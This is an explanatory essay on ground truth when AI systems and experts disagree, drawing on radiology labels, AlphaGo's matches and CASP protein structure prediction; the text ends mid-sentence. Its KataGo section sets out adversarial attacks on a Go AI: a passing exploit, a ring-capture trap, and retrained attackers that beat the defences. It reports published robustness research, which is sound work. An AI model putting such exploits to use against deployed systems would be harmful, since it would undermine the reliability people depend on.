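# Kinds of ground truth that settle disputes between AI systems and experts

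## What it takes to settle a dispute between an AI system and experts

Ground truth is the answer that counts as correct when someone scores a claim or a prediction. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) gives the general sense of the phrase as information that objective evidence has shown to be true. But people who build AI systems use it to mean the labels in a data set that they use to train and score a system, such as the diagnosis attached to each X-ray. The difference matters when an AI system and human experts disagree, because in many fields the experts wrote the labels.

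Some disputes between an AI system and experts can be settled by a deciding test, a procedure that produces the ground truth independently of either side's opinion. For example, a game can be played to its end, an instrument can take a reading, a forecast can be compared with what happened, or a computer can check a proof step by step. Other disputes have no test that everyone accepts, and moral disagreements are the standard example. Philosophers have long argued over whether moral questions have no answers or just no way to show what the answers are. That argument is easier to judge after looking at what makes the successful tests work.

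### When experts write the answer key

Suppose experts answer a set of yes/no questions, get 90% of them right, and their answers become the key. An AI system that copies every expert answer scores 100%, though it is right only 90% of the time. Another system is right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent of the experts' errors. On 1,000 questions, it would match the key on 873 of the 900 that the experts got right and on 3 of the 100 they got wrong, for a score of 87.6%. It would lose credit on 124 questions, including 97 that it got right and the experts got wrong. A system that made no errors would score 90%.

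If the experts are right with probability *p* and the system with probability *q*, independently, the system's score is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so anyone who knew *p* could solve for *q* and recover the 97%. But *p* cannot be calculated from the expert labels. One partial substitute is the rate at which experts agree with one another. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* derives a correction from kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, and shows that without it the usual figures understate how accurate a diagnostic test is. This helps with mistakes that experts make separately, but not with a mistake they all learned in the same training, because their agreement stays high.

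By convention, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, researchers treat the reference as 100% accurate, so every disagreement counts as an error by the new test. The new test's measured accuracy is therefore too high if it shares the reference's errors and too low if it does not. In simulations from *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference often did little harm when researchers compared two tests by the simple difference in their error rates. Strong bias appeared only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. A system that learned from expert labels is likely to share the reference's errors, so comparing it with an independent system risks this bias.

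Imperfect labels can rank weak systems well, but they also become unreliable as a system approaches the labellers' own level, where the interesting disputes are. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, includes an estimate that 97.1% of its labels are correct. A score much above that would mean agreeing with the labellers' errors. The best model scored 86.13%, so label errors were not what held it back.

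A majority vote of experts is a less reliable answer key when the experts disagree among themselves. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, model an expert as a biased coin. If 60% of doctors give the majority answer, another doctor should match it about 60% of the time, which is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. They checked this on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority vote of five radiologists as the key and comparing AI models with three other radiologists. One task was to spot support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. On images where the five agreed, the three radiologists scored 0.98 out of 1 and the leading models scored more than 0.20 lower. On images where the five split three to two, and the key was therefore least reliable, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76.

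### Expert labels in use

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) describe this problem at a large American hospital they call Urbanside. They observed its radiology department for eleven months of 2019 while the department's managers, themselves radiologists, considered five AI tools. All five had impressive reported results. For example, the tool that estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray had a reported score of 0.989 out of 1. The managers then ran pilot studies, using labels supplied mostly by Urbanside's own radiologists, and were disappointed by all five tools.

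The managers first suspected the AI tools, then examined the labels. Radiologists judge skeletal age with several competing atlases, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. When the managers projected one of their own brain tumour labels onto a screen, they disliked it and began describing how each of them would have drawn the border differently. One of them said, "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!"

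The mammogram tool's developers had validated it against biopsies, but Urbanside's pilot relied mostly on one radiologist's judgement, which is a weaker reference. The poor result therefore does not establish whether the tool was bad. It may have performed poorly on a new hospital's images, or the radiologist may have been wrong. The managers took three of the five tools further, for reasons such as speed and the lack of a better method. A field study of one department cannot measure how often expert labels are wrong. But Lebovitz and colleagues cite medical literature that puts diagnostic errors at 10 to 20% of cases, so it is fair, and perhaps generous, to assume that experts are right 90% of the time.

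Measuring experts' accuracy requires questions whose answers are already known from another source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test doctoral-level specialists as they checked AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers planted a quarter of the claims. Four out of five planted claims contained an error the researchers had inserted, and the rest were narrow claims they had confirmed against the cited source. The specialists judged 60.8% of the planted claims correctly, even though they knew that hidden tests existed and that full payment depended on passing them. Because most of the planted claims contained errors, this figure mostly reflects how often specialists caught mistakes, and their accuracy on ordinary claims could well be higher.

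Huang and colleagues then changed the specialist's task. An AI system that disagreed with the current label had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided whether that evidence was stronger than the existing rationale. After four rounds, accuracy on the planted claims reached 90.9%. Experts seem to be much better at judging an argument than at labelling from scratch. However, the AI system, which is a party to the dispute, now helps to write the answer key. The planted claims justify trusting the result, because their answers depended on neither the AI system nor the experts.

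The choice of answer key can change a study's conclusion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately fallible AI classifier trained on a public archive's labels. Scored against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. The researchers then scored the same decisions against a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees, using only the 27 images that the panel thought clear enough to call. Accuracy now rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When the archive and the classifier had both missed a case, scoring against the archive marked students right for missing it too and wrong for spotting it. But the panel's answers are also opinions,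 and its members agreed rather poorly before they conferred. Dropping 23 images also makes any effect harder to detect. The experiment therefore shows that the result depended on the answer key, but not which key was right.

### Four kinds of deciding test

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a similar complaint about training in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that when a human rater judges an AI system's answers before anyone sees their consequences, the rater usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They want systems to learn from consequences instead, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. A test that decides a dispute provides the same kind of outside signal.

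The rules of a game determine who won. Once both sides accept the rules of Go, the player who is ahead under those rules at the end has won, and there is no further fact about who "really" won. This is a rule-defined outcome, as were the results of the matches between the program AlphaGo and professional players. Such an outcome is only indirect evidence of whether a particular move was good, since the winner may have recovered from a blunder.

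A physical measurement works differently, because its result can be wrong about something in the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, most philosophers accept that measuring means interacting with a concrete system to represent some aspect of it in abstract terms, such as numbers. The instrument responds to the object, not to anyone's opinion of it. Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues, in setting the terms of a bet about AI's reliance on human labels, contrast diagnoses of cancer or depression, which usually take a physician's judgement, with a diagnosis of hypertension, which follows almost mechanically from a cuff's blood pressure reading. CASP, a recurring blind test in which researchers predict the structures of proteins, checks the predictions against laboratory measurements. People still have to calibrate the instrument and interpret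 its signal, so judgement enters at an earlier stage.

When a later event will settle the dispute, the parties commit to their predictions and wait. A dry Tuesday hardly refutes a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, so scorers average over many such forecasts. Someone also has to record what happened, and the record can be wrong. The forecast verification page at CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, lists errors in the instruments, in where observers sample, and in the analysis that adapts observations to the scale of the forecast. According to the page, forecasters usually ignore these errors, "rightly or wrongly".

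A computer-checked proof requires no instrument and no waiting. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. If the kernel works properly, acceptance shows that the theorem, as written in that language, follows from the axioms. A person still has to read the theorem to find out whether it means the same as the claim mathematicians had been arguing about. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in this form in November 2026, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

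### Six features a test may have

A test is *fixed in advance* if both sides know, before any result comes in, what will count as being right. The knee X-ray panel doesn't meet this standard, because Baltay and colleagues convened it after a first look at the data had shown disagreement among the students, the classifier and the archive. That disagreement was a sensible reason to want a second opinion, but anyone who dislikes the panel's verdict can object that the panel was convened after the first results were known.

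*Independence* means that the result does not depend on the judgement of either party. The basic reason for wanting it, given in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a comparison of automatic graders, is that statistics about how often graders disagree cannot show which of them is correct. The researchers brought in human reviewers and hid every automatic verdict from them, which made the reviewers independent in disputes among the graders but would not help settle a dispute between the graders and the reviewers. Independence also comes in degrees. A second panel of radiologists with the same training offers less of it than a biopsy does.

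A test is *repeatable* if other people can run it again and see whether they get the same answer. Anyone with a computer can rerun a proof checker. A hurricane makes landfall only once, although others can recheck the recorded data. Skeletal-age readings can be redone, but the same reader may give a different age for the same image.

*Fit* is how closely the question a test settles matches the one the parties disagreed about. One of Urbanside's managers found that the people who labelled the mammograms had worked without the patients' earlier images, to keep the comparison with the AI tool fair. Ignoring those images in a clinic would be malpractice, so the labels recorded how well people read mammograms under conditions that should not occur in patient care.

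Errors in a test are *correctable* if people can find and fix them. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes how the AI model Claude Opus 4.5's score on one benchmark rose after its answers exposed bugs in the human-written grading code. *TamilEOT* reports that listening to the clips again revealed three mistakes among 197 human judgements. People could recheck the code in the first case and the recordings in the second.

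Finally, a test is *timely* if its result arrives while it can still affect what people do. As one Urbanside manager complained, it takes at least a year to learn whether a mammogram reader missed a cancer, and a hospital may have to decide on a tool sooner than that. Timeliness often conflicts with fit, because long-term follow-up answers the question patients care about, but a department may only have time to get a second reading from a colleague.

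### A fact and a test that shows it

All six features are properties of tests, and a disputed fact may be definite even when every available test for it is poor. Lebovitz and colleagues mention the patient who never comes back. The radiologist may never learn whether the diagnosis was right and the treatment worked, or the diagnosis was wrong and the patient either recovered anyway or got worse and went to another doctor.

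Even careful measurement leaves a gap between what is true and what can be known. In the international vocabulary of measurement, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a note to the entry on *true quantity value* describes one approach in which the true value of a quantity is "considered unique and, in practice, unknowable". In another approach, a quantity has a set of true values because no definition of it is ever complete, and nobody can know that set either. Both approaches accept that there is something to measure even though no test is perfect.

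A procedure can also return an answer when it is doubtful that a single correct answer exists. Kucharski gives the example of a data set of Reddit comments that people had tagged with emotions. Five people read the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different responses. The data set's rule kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so "approval" became the ground truth, although three of the five had not chosen it. An AI model that learned from such labels matched the consensus better than 87% of the human taggers did. Kucharski argues that, at best, the model had learned the rule for combining their answers.

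Some cases are harder to classify. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, and built a benchmark from 92 pairs on which the researchers had clear preferences. Other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model agreed 60% of the time. One reader objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, which is little time to form a considered opinion. There is presumably a fact about which proposal in a pair would have taught the field more, and a funder could partly establish it by funding both projects and waiting for the results. The benchmark contains only the preferences, so it cannot show how much of the model's disagreement with the researchers is the model's mistake.

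## AlphaGo and KataGo: results fixed by the rules of Go

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, played five games of Go in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Five months earlier AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil, but Fan ranked far below Lee, and most of the top professionals who commented expected Lee to win easily.

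That February, CTV News reported that Lee Sedol predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1 and thought AlphaGo had not had enough time to improve since October. He rated the program slightly below himself, not "a few levels" below, according to a translator's correction to a news story by Youkyung Lee (2016). Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player, also predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1, according to Asia Pacific Memo. But Hajin Lee, a professional player and the secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reports that on the eve of the match, after hearing an explanation of the algorithm, Lee Sedol felt less sure of a clean sweep but still expected to win. Yoon (2016) wrote in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m* that Lee told reporters he might lose one game through a human mistake.

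AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

### How the rules pick a winner

Google DeepMind (2016) announced that the games would follow Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of points on the board that the player's stones occupy or surround. White also receives the komi, extra points that compensate for Black's advantage of moving first.

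The winner of a Go game is decided by counting points, without anyone assessing how well either side played. If Black ends with 185 of the board's 361 points and White with 176, the komi of 7.5 points raises White's score to 183.5, and Black wins by 1.5. If one of Black's points had gone to White instead, White would have won by half a point, 184.5 to 184. The half point in the komi prevents draws.

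People chose the size of the komi, so the winner of a close game depends partly on a convention. With a komi of 6.5, which is also common, Black would win the second of these games. But both sides know the komi before the first move and can plan for it, as AlphaGo's developers did. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that they trained the part of the program that evaluates positions specifically for a komi of 7.5.

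All five games in Seoul ended in resignation, so nobody counted points. A resignation replaces the count with the judgement of the losing player, who has the least desire to reach that conclusion but can still be wrong. AlphaGo resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 10%, and a program with a poor estimate could resign games it could have won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a check on this for a later version, AlphaGo Zero. The researchers turned resignation off in a tenth of its practice games, then set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would have given up a game the program could have won.

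Scoring an ordinary game between people also takes judgement. When both players pass, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning unable to escape capture if play continued, and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee. Programs that play millions of games against themselves cannot settle the score this way, so their developers usually have them use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero under these rules but scored its matches by Chinese rules. The two sets of rules give the same winner if the players have already captured the dead stones, but they can give different winners if the players stop earlier.

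### Learning from wins and losses

AlphaGo's training began with expert labels. A neural network learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions, and it picked the human's move 57% of the time. The network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Each game produced a single reward at the end, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training made the network's moves slightly more likely in similar positions if it had won, and slightly less likely if it had lost. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate people.

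Silver and colleagues trained a second network to predict the winner from an unfinished position, using 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible continuations and scored the positions it reached by averaging this network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game, so its evaluations of unfinished games were based on the results of finished ones.

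AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. Its developers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. On a set of professional games, this network chose the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught one. By that measure the human-trained network was better, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. A hospital department with only its radiologists' labels could not have discovered such a reversal, because it would have had no equivalent of game results to check the labels against.

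### What a 4–1 score proves

Suppose Lee and AlphaGo had been equally strong, so that each game was a coin toss. AlphaGo would then win at least four of the five games in 6 of the 32 possible sequences of results, or 18.75% of the time. The match alone was therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo was the better player.

But the result was strong evidence against Lee and Ke Jie's forecast. Someone who expects Lee to win 4–1 presumably gives him about an 80% chance in each game. At those odds, AlphaGo would win four or more of the five games only 0.7% of the time. The dispute in March 2016 was mostly about whether Lee would win comfortably, and five games were enough to settle that.

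The match tested only part of what Lee had said, because he based his opinion of AlphaGo on the October games and DeepMind kept working on the program afterward. In ratings from a later tournament among AlphaGo's versions, the version that played Lee was almost 600 points above the one that played Fan Hui, enough to win about 97% of games between them. Lee may have judged the October program correctly and underestimated only how much it could improve in five months.

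| Match | AlphaGo's record | Chance of doing at least as well if the players were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, October 2015 (formal games) | 5–0 | 3.1% |
| Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 18.75% |
| Top professionals online, December 2016 to January 2017 | 60–0 | about 1 in a billion billion |
| Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3–0 | 12.5% |

AlphaGo's 60–0 record in the online series is stronger evidence than its match against Ke Jie, because three games can prove very little by themselves. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time, so AlphaGo's chance against these opponents was probably above 95%. The online record shows that AlphaGo was far better than professionals by January 2017. It doesn't show whether, or by how much, AlphaGo was better than Lee the previous March, because DeepMind used a newer version, AlphaGo Master, for both the online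 games and the Ke Jie match.

The result of a match also depends on which games count. Fan Hui and AlphaGo played five informal games in the same week as their formal ones, with less time to think, and Fan Hui won two of them. The two sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match. Without that agreement, a supporter of Fan Hui could have cited the combined score of 8–2, and someone else could have objected to counting the faster games.

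DeepMind required stronger evidence than a five-game match when it compared its own programs. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games. A version that was only as strong as the current best would pass that test about 2% of the time.

Players usually express differences in strength as Elo ratings. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the formula for the share of games A should win is

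*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>).

Solving for the gap gives *R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub> = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(*E* / (1 − *E*)). An 80% score makes the ratio 4, so the gap is about 241 points. (The formula in the 2016 paper has *e* in place of 10, but the paper's example, in which 230 points correspond to a 79% chance, only works with 10.) This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only five games. A standard 95% confidence interval for AlphaGo's chance of winning each game runs from 28% to 99.5%, which corresponds to a gap anywhere from 160 points in Lee's favour to more than 900 in AlphaGo's.

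The formula gives an infinite rating gap for a 60–0 score, which means only that the opponents were too weak to measure AlphaGo's strength. Playing other programs can get round this, but Silver and colleagues warn that ratings from games among AlphaGo's versions come out unrealistically high. They added the results against Fan Hui and Lee to tie the scale to human players, so the ratings' comparison with people depends heavily on a handful of games.

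### Whether a single move was good

In the second game in Seoul, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, called it creative and unique, and Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a diary of the match, also mentions creative moves that experts had not expected. AlphaGo won the game, but the result depended on all 211 moves. Another professional, An Younggil, thought control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. If so, later moves may have contributed more to the win than the 37th.

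Move 167 in the same game looked like a blunder to commentators because it gave Lee a chance to fight back. AlphaGo tries to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It will choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. The margin doesn't matter under the rules either, so a move that loses points can be correct. For the same reason, Ke Jie's half-point loss in the first game of his match against AlphaGo is poor evidence that the game was close.

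Whether a move was a mistake has a definite answer. With komi at 7.5, one side would win from any given position if both played perfectly. A move is a mistake if it turns a winning position into a losing one. But nobody can calculate this for an ordinary mid-game position. Silver and colleagues estimate about 250 legal moves in a typical position and about 150 moves in a game, which gives roughly 10<sup>360</sup> sequences to check.

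A disputed move can be judged approximately by playing many games from the position before it, some with that move and some with the alternative the experts prefer, and comparing the win rates. If one move wins 55% of the time and the other 50%, it takes about 1,600 games with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. People could never play that many, but programs can, and AlphaGo's training relied on a looser version of the same idea. The training rewarded all of the winner's moves, including the bad ones, but across a million games the good moves turn up more often on the winning side.

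This test measures how good a move is for the players who finish the games. A move that needs a precise follow-up may do well if AlphaGo finishes the game and badly if amateurs do. If the same program plays both sides, any position it consistently misjudges will get the wrong win rate, however many games it plays. The next case shows that this can happen to a program far stronger than any person.

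### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero, and in 2022 it was the strongest publicly available. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it.

In normal self-play, a program trains against itself. The attacking program instead trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side's moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary program would assume an opponent like itself. It could query the network but not see the weights. A new program would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the researchers started it against older, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win. Like any other player, the attacker could only place stones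 or pass, and its reward, like AlphaGo's, depended on whether it won or lost.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without lookahead, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker fenced off one corner and left scattered stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo was dominant. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the attacker's scattered stones were alive, so KataGo got no points for the empty areas around them, and the attacker won with the points from its corner.

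Human players would have called those stones dead, removed them and given KataGo the game. Critics suggested that KataGo had passed because it had learned, or was set up, to play as people do, in which case the attack had only exploited a difference between two ways of counting. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play. They had also configured it to use the computer rules, variants of which were the most common in its training. KataGo had therefore lost under the rules it was supposed to follow.

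The researchers are right about who won, but the critics have a point that the wins are weak evidence against calling KataGo superhuman. People mean that it is superhuman at the game humans play, and the trick works only under a different scoring convention. The attack also mostly failed once KataGo looked even a few moves ahead.

A second attack settled the matter. The researchers changed KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had useful moves, and the first attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new attacker against this modified KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training budget. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. The scoring of these games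 cannot be disputed, because the captured stones are removed from the board.

This attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The ban on passing had weakened KataGo in positions where passing is the best move, so the researchers also tested the attacker against the original KataGo, and the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

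The attacker plays badly enough that amateurs beat it, but people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The same player also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

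KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the program's practice games in December 2022, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the improved KataGo, its win rate recovered to 47%. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others. KataGo's May 2024 network had done more of this practice, but a newly trained attacker still beat it in 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, again by capturing a ring. A different attacker won 91% of games against a December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones that a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from winning back. That attack also depends on a detail of the rules, but KataGo had trained with the rule, and giving them up would have gained it nothing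 even without the rule.

For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, still won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. At 4,096 positions it won only 4%, so this defence made some attacks much harder. But the last attacker in the series, trained with more computing power, won 42% of games even at 65,536 positions. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, in case the old design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

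Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack is easy, but defending against one that can adapt is hard. They suspect that self-play leaves programs vulnerable, because a program that only plays opponents with the same blind spots is unlikely to have them exposed. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, and networks trained since then may not share its weaknesses.

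### What "better at Go" means

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional, and amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can describe this. The attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to ordinary amateurs would put it below them, and they are far below KataGo. Elo ratings work only when players can be ranked on a single scale of strength, which is very nearly true of the usual opponents in Go.

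Whether KataGo is better than humans therefore depends on how its opponents may prepare. It is better than any human who simply sits down and plays, and the attacks don't change that. It does worse against opponents who may first practise without limit against a copy of it. A competent amateur can avoid the ring trap after a short explanation, an ability KataGo lacked in 2022. Lee Sedol could study AlphaGo's published games against Fan Hui, but he had no copy of AlphaGo to practise on. Nobody knows how the AlphaGo of 2016 would have fared against an attacker trained on a copy of it. A hint comes from work that Wang and colleagues cite, in which another team trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. The attacker won 65% of games with the replica searching 800 positions per move.

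Someone choosing a program to analyse their games can reasonably go by its results against ordinary opponents, but someone betting money on it against strangers who have had months to study it should care more about its worst results. The rules of Go determine only who won each game, so people still have to decide which opponents should count.

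## AlphaFold at CASP: predictions compared with measured protein structures

The shape of a protein is a physical fact, unlike the result of a Go game, and the experts who measure it can be wrong. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of about 20 kinds, and most chains fold into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quickly and cheaply. Measuring the folded shape is much harder and sometimes takes years, so researchers have hoped since the 1960s to calculate it from that order.

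AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures, and it compares each new sequence with related ones from other species. If two positions in a chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. When AlphaFold's prediction differs from a laboratory's published structure, AlphaFold is usually wrong, but biologists can often find the exceptions by checking the laboratory's raw data.

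### The blind design

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. It tests methods on protein structures that nobody has published yet, because developers can easily build a method that does well on structures they have already seen.

CASP (2026) describes the procedure for its seventeenth round, CASP17. The organisers asked laboratories for details of structures they expected to make public before September. From late April they released the sequences of these targets, and research groups submitted predicted atomic coordinates. Groups usually have three weeks to respond, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, though automatic servers get only a few days. As the laboratories' coordinates arrived, independent assessors compared them with the predictions. Assessors may not compete in the category they judge, and competitors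 may not contact them directly.

The scoring is mostly fixed in advance. Assessors may add new measures of accuracy, but where possible they also apply the previous round's measures, so readers can see how a change in measures affects the results.

Blind targets have become more important as general-purpose AI models train on large amounts of biological data, because a model can't recall a structure that nobody has solved. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* mentions a benchmark on which such models beat the best automatic methods from early CASP rounds under the same conditions. But the answers to those rounds have been public for decades, and Ouyang argues that the models recall structures instead of working them out. Zheng's *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026) found that AI agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and known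 structures, and much worse without it. That result fits Ouyang's view but doesn't prove it, because AlphaFold also needs related sequences.

### Scoring a prediction

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. Software lays the predicted chain over the measured one and finds how far each residue (each amino acid in the chain) is from its measured position, using one carbon atom in the chain's backbone as the marker. It then counts the residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. If *P*<sub>d</sub> is the percentage of residues within *d* ångströms,

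GDT_TS = (*P*<sub>1</sub> + *P*<sub>2</sub> + *P*<sub>4</sub> + *P*<sub>8</sub>) / 4.

Suppose 70% of the residues are within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. The score is (70 + 90 + 98 + 100) / 4 = 89.5. A residue that is 0.9 Å out gets full credit, one that is 3 Å out gets half, and one that is 9 Å out gets none.

The cutoffs limit how much a few badly placed residues can lower the score. If 95 residues in a chain of 100 are 0.5 Å out and a loose tail of five is 30 Å out, the root-mean-square error is high, at 6.7 Å, but GDT_TS is 95. A prediction with every residue 6.7 Å out would have the same root-mean-square error but a GDT_TS of only 25.

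GDT_TS covers only the backbone, but most of a protein's chemistry depends on the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the backbone. It also can't distinguish an error of 0.2 Å from one of 0.9 Å, so it becomes less informative as predictions improve.

### From CASP14 to CASP17

AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4, and only 5 of its 93 predictions scored below 70, according to *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*. Leaving out the worst 5% of residues, DeepMind calculated a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method.

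By CASP16, in 2024, predicting the shape of a single compact protein was nearly a solved problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least the overall fold was right for every target. The remaining errors included irregular stretches of chain and proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, add that large size was the biggest obstacle. Of the 21 cases where even the best prediction scored below 90, only three came from targets with fewer than 500 residues. The best single entrant was an automatic server built around AlphaFold. For much of CASP's history, groups that let human experts adjust the predictions had beaten the servers.

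Predictions were much worse for other kinds of target. Predictors did poorly on RNA, a molecule related to DNA, whenever they had no similar known structure to copy. For one RNA target, the closest prediction missed all six unusual pairings between the RNA's building blocks. Antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize were also difficult, probably because the two partners have no shared evolutionary history for the software to use. The best group on these still scored poorly on three of eight.

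Scores for single proteins barely rose between 2022 and 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Errors in hospital labels limit comparisons in the same way, but biologists can estimate the errors in a measured structure by measuring the protein again.

CASP17 concentrated on the areas where prediction had failed, and its results came out around a conference in Rome that began on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and chooses among their answers. The report gives ranks without scores, and its information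 came from the supercomputing centre itself. A team can come first in immune complexes and still get many of them wrong, so the ranking doesn't show how much prediction has improved since 2024.

### How a structure is measured

Of the 101 targets in CASP16, 48 came from X-ray crystallography, 49 from cryo-electron microscopy and two from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Researchers infer the arrangement of atoms from the data these methods produce, rather than seeing it directly. The coordinates that CASP treats as correct are therefore a model fitted to observations, much like the reconstructions of past weather that meteorologists use to score forecasts.

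In crystallography, researchers grow a crystal containing a huge number of copies of the protein in regular rows, then send X-rays through it. The electrons in the crystal scatter the rays into a pattern of spots. A detector records how bright each spot is, but it can't record the phase of the wave that made it, which is where the wave's crests fall relative to those of the other waves. A computer needs both brightness and phase to calculate a density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are. Crystallographers often estimate the missing phases by molecular replacement. They take a structure they expect to be similar, work out how it would sit in the crystal, and use its phases to make a first map. They then build the protein's actual chain into the map, calculate better phases from it, and repeat.

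To see how well the finished model explains the data, they calculate the spots it would produce and compare them with the real ones:

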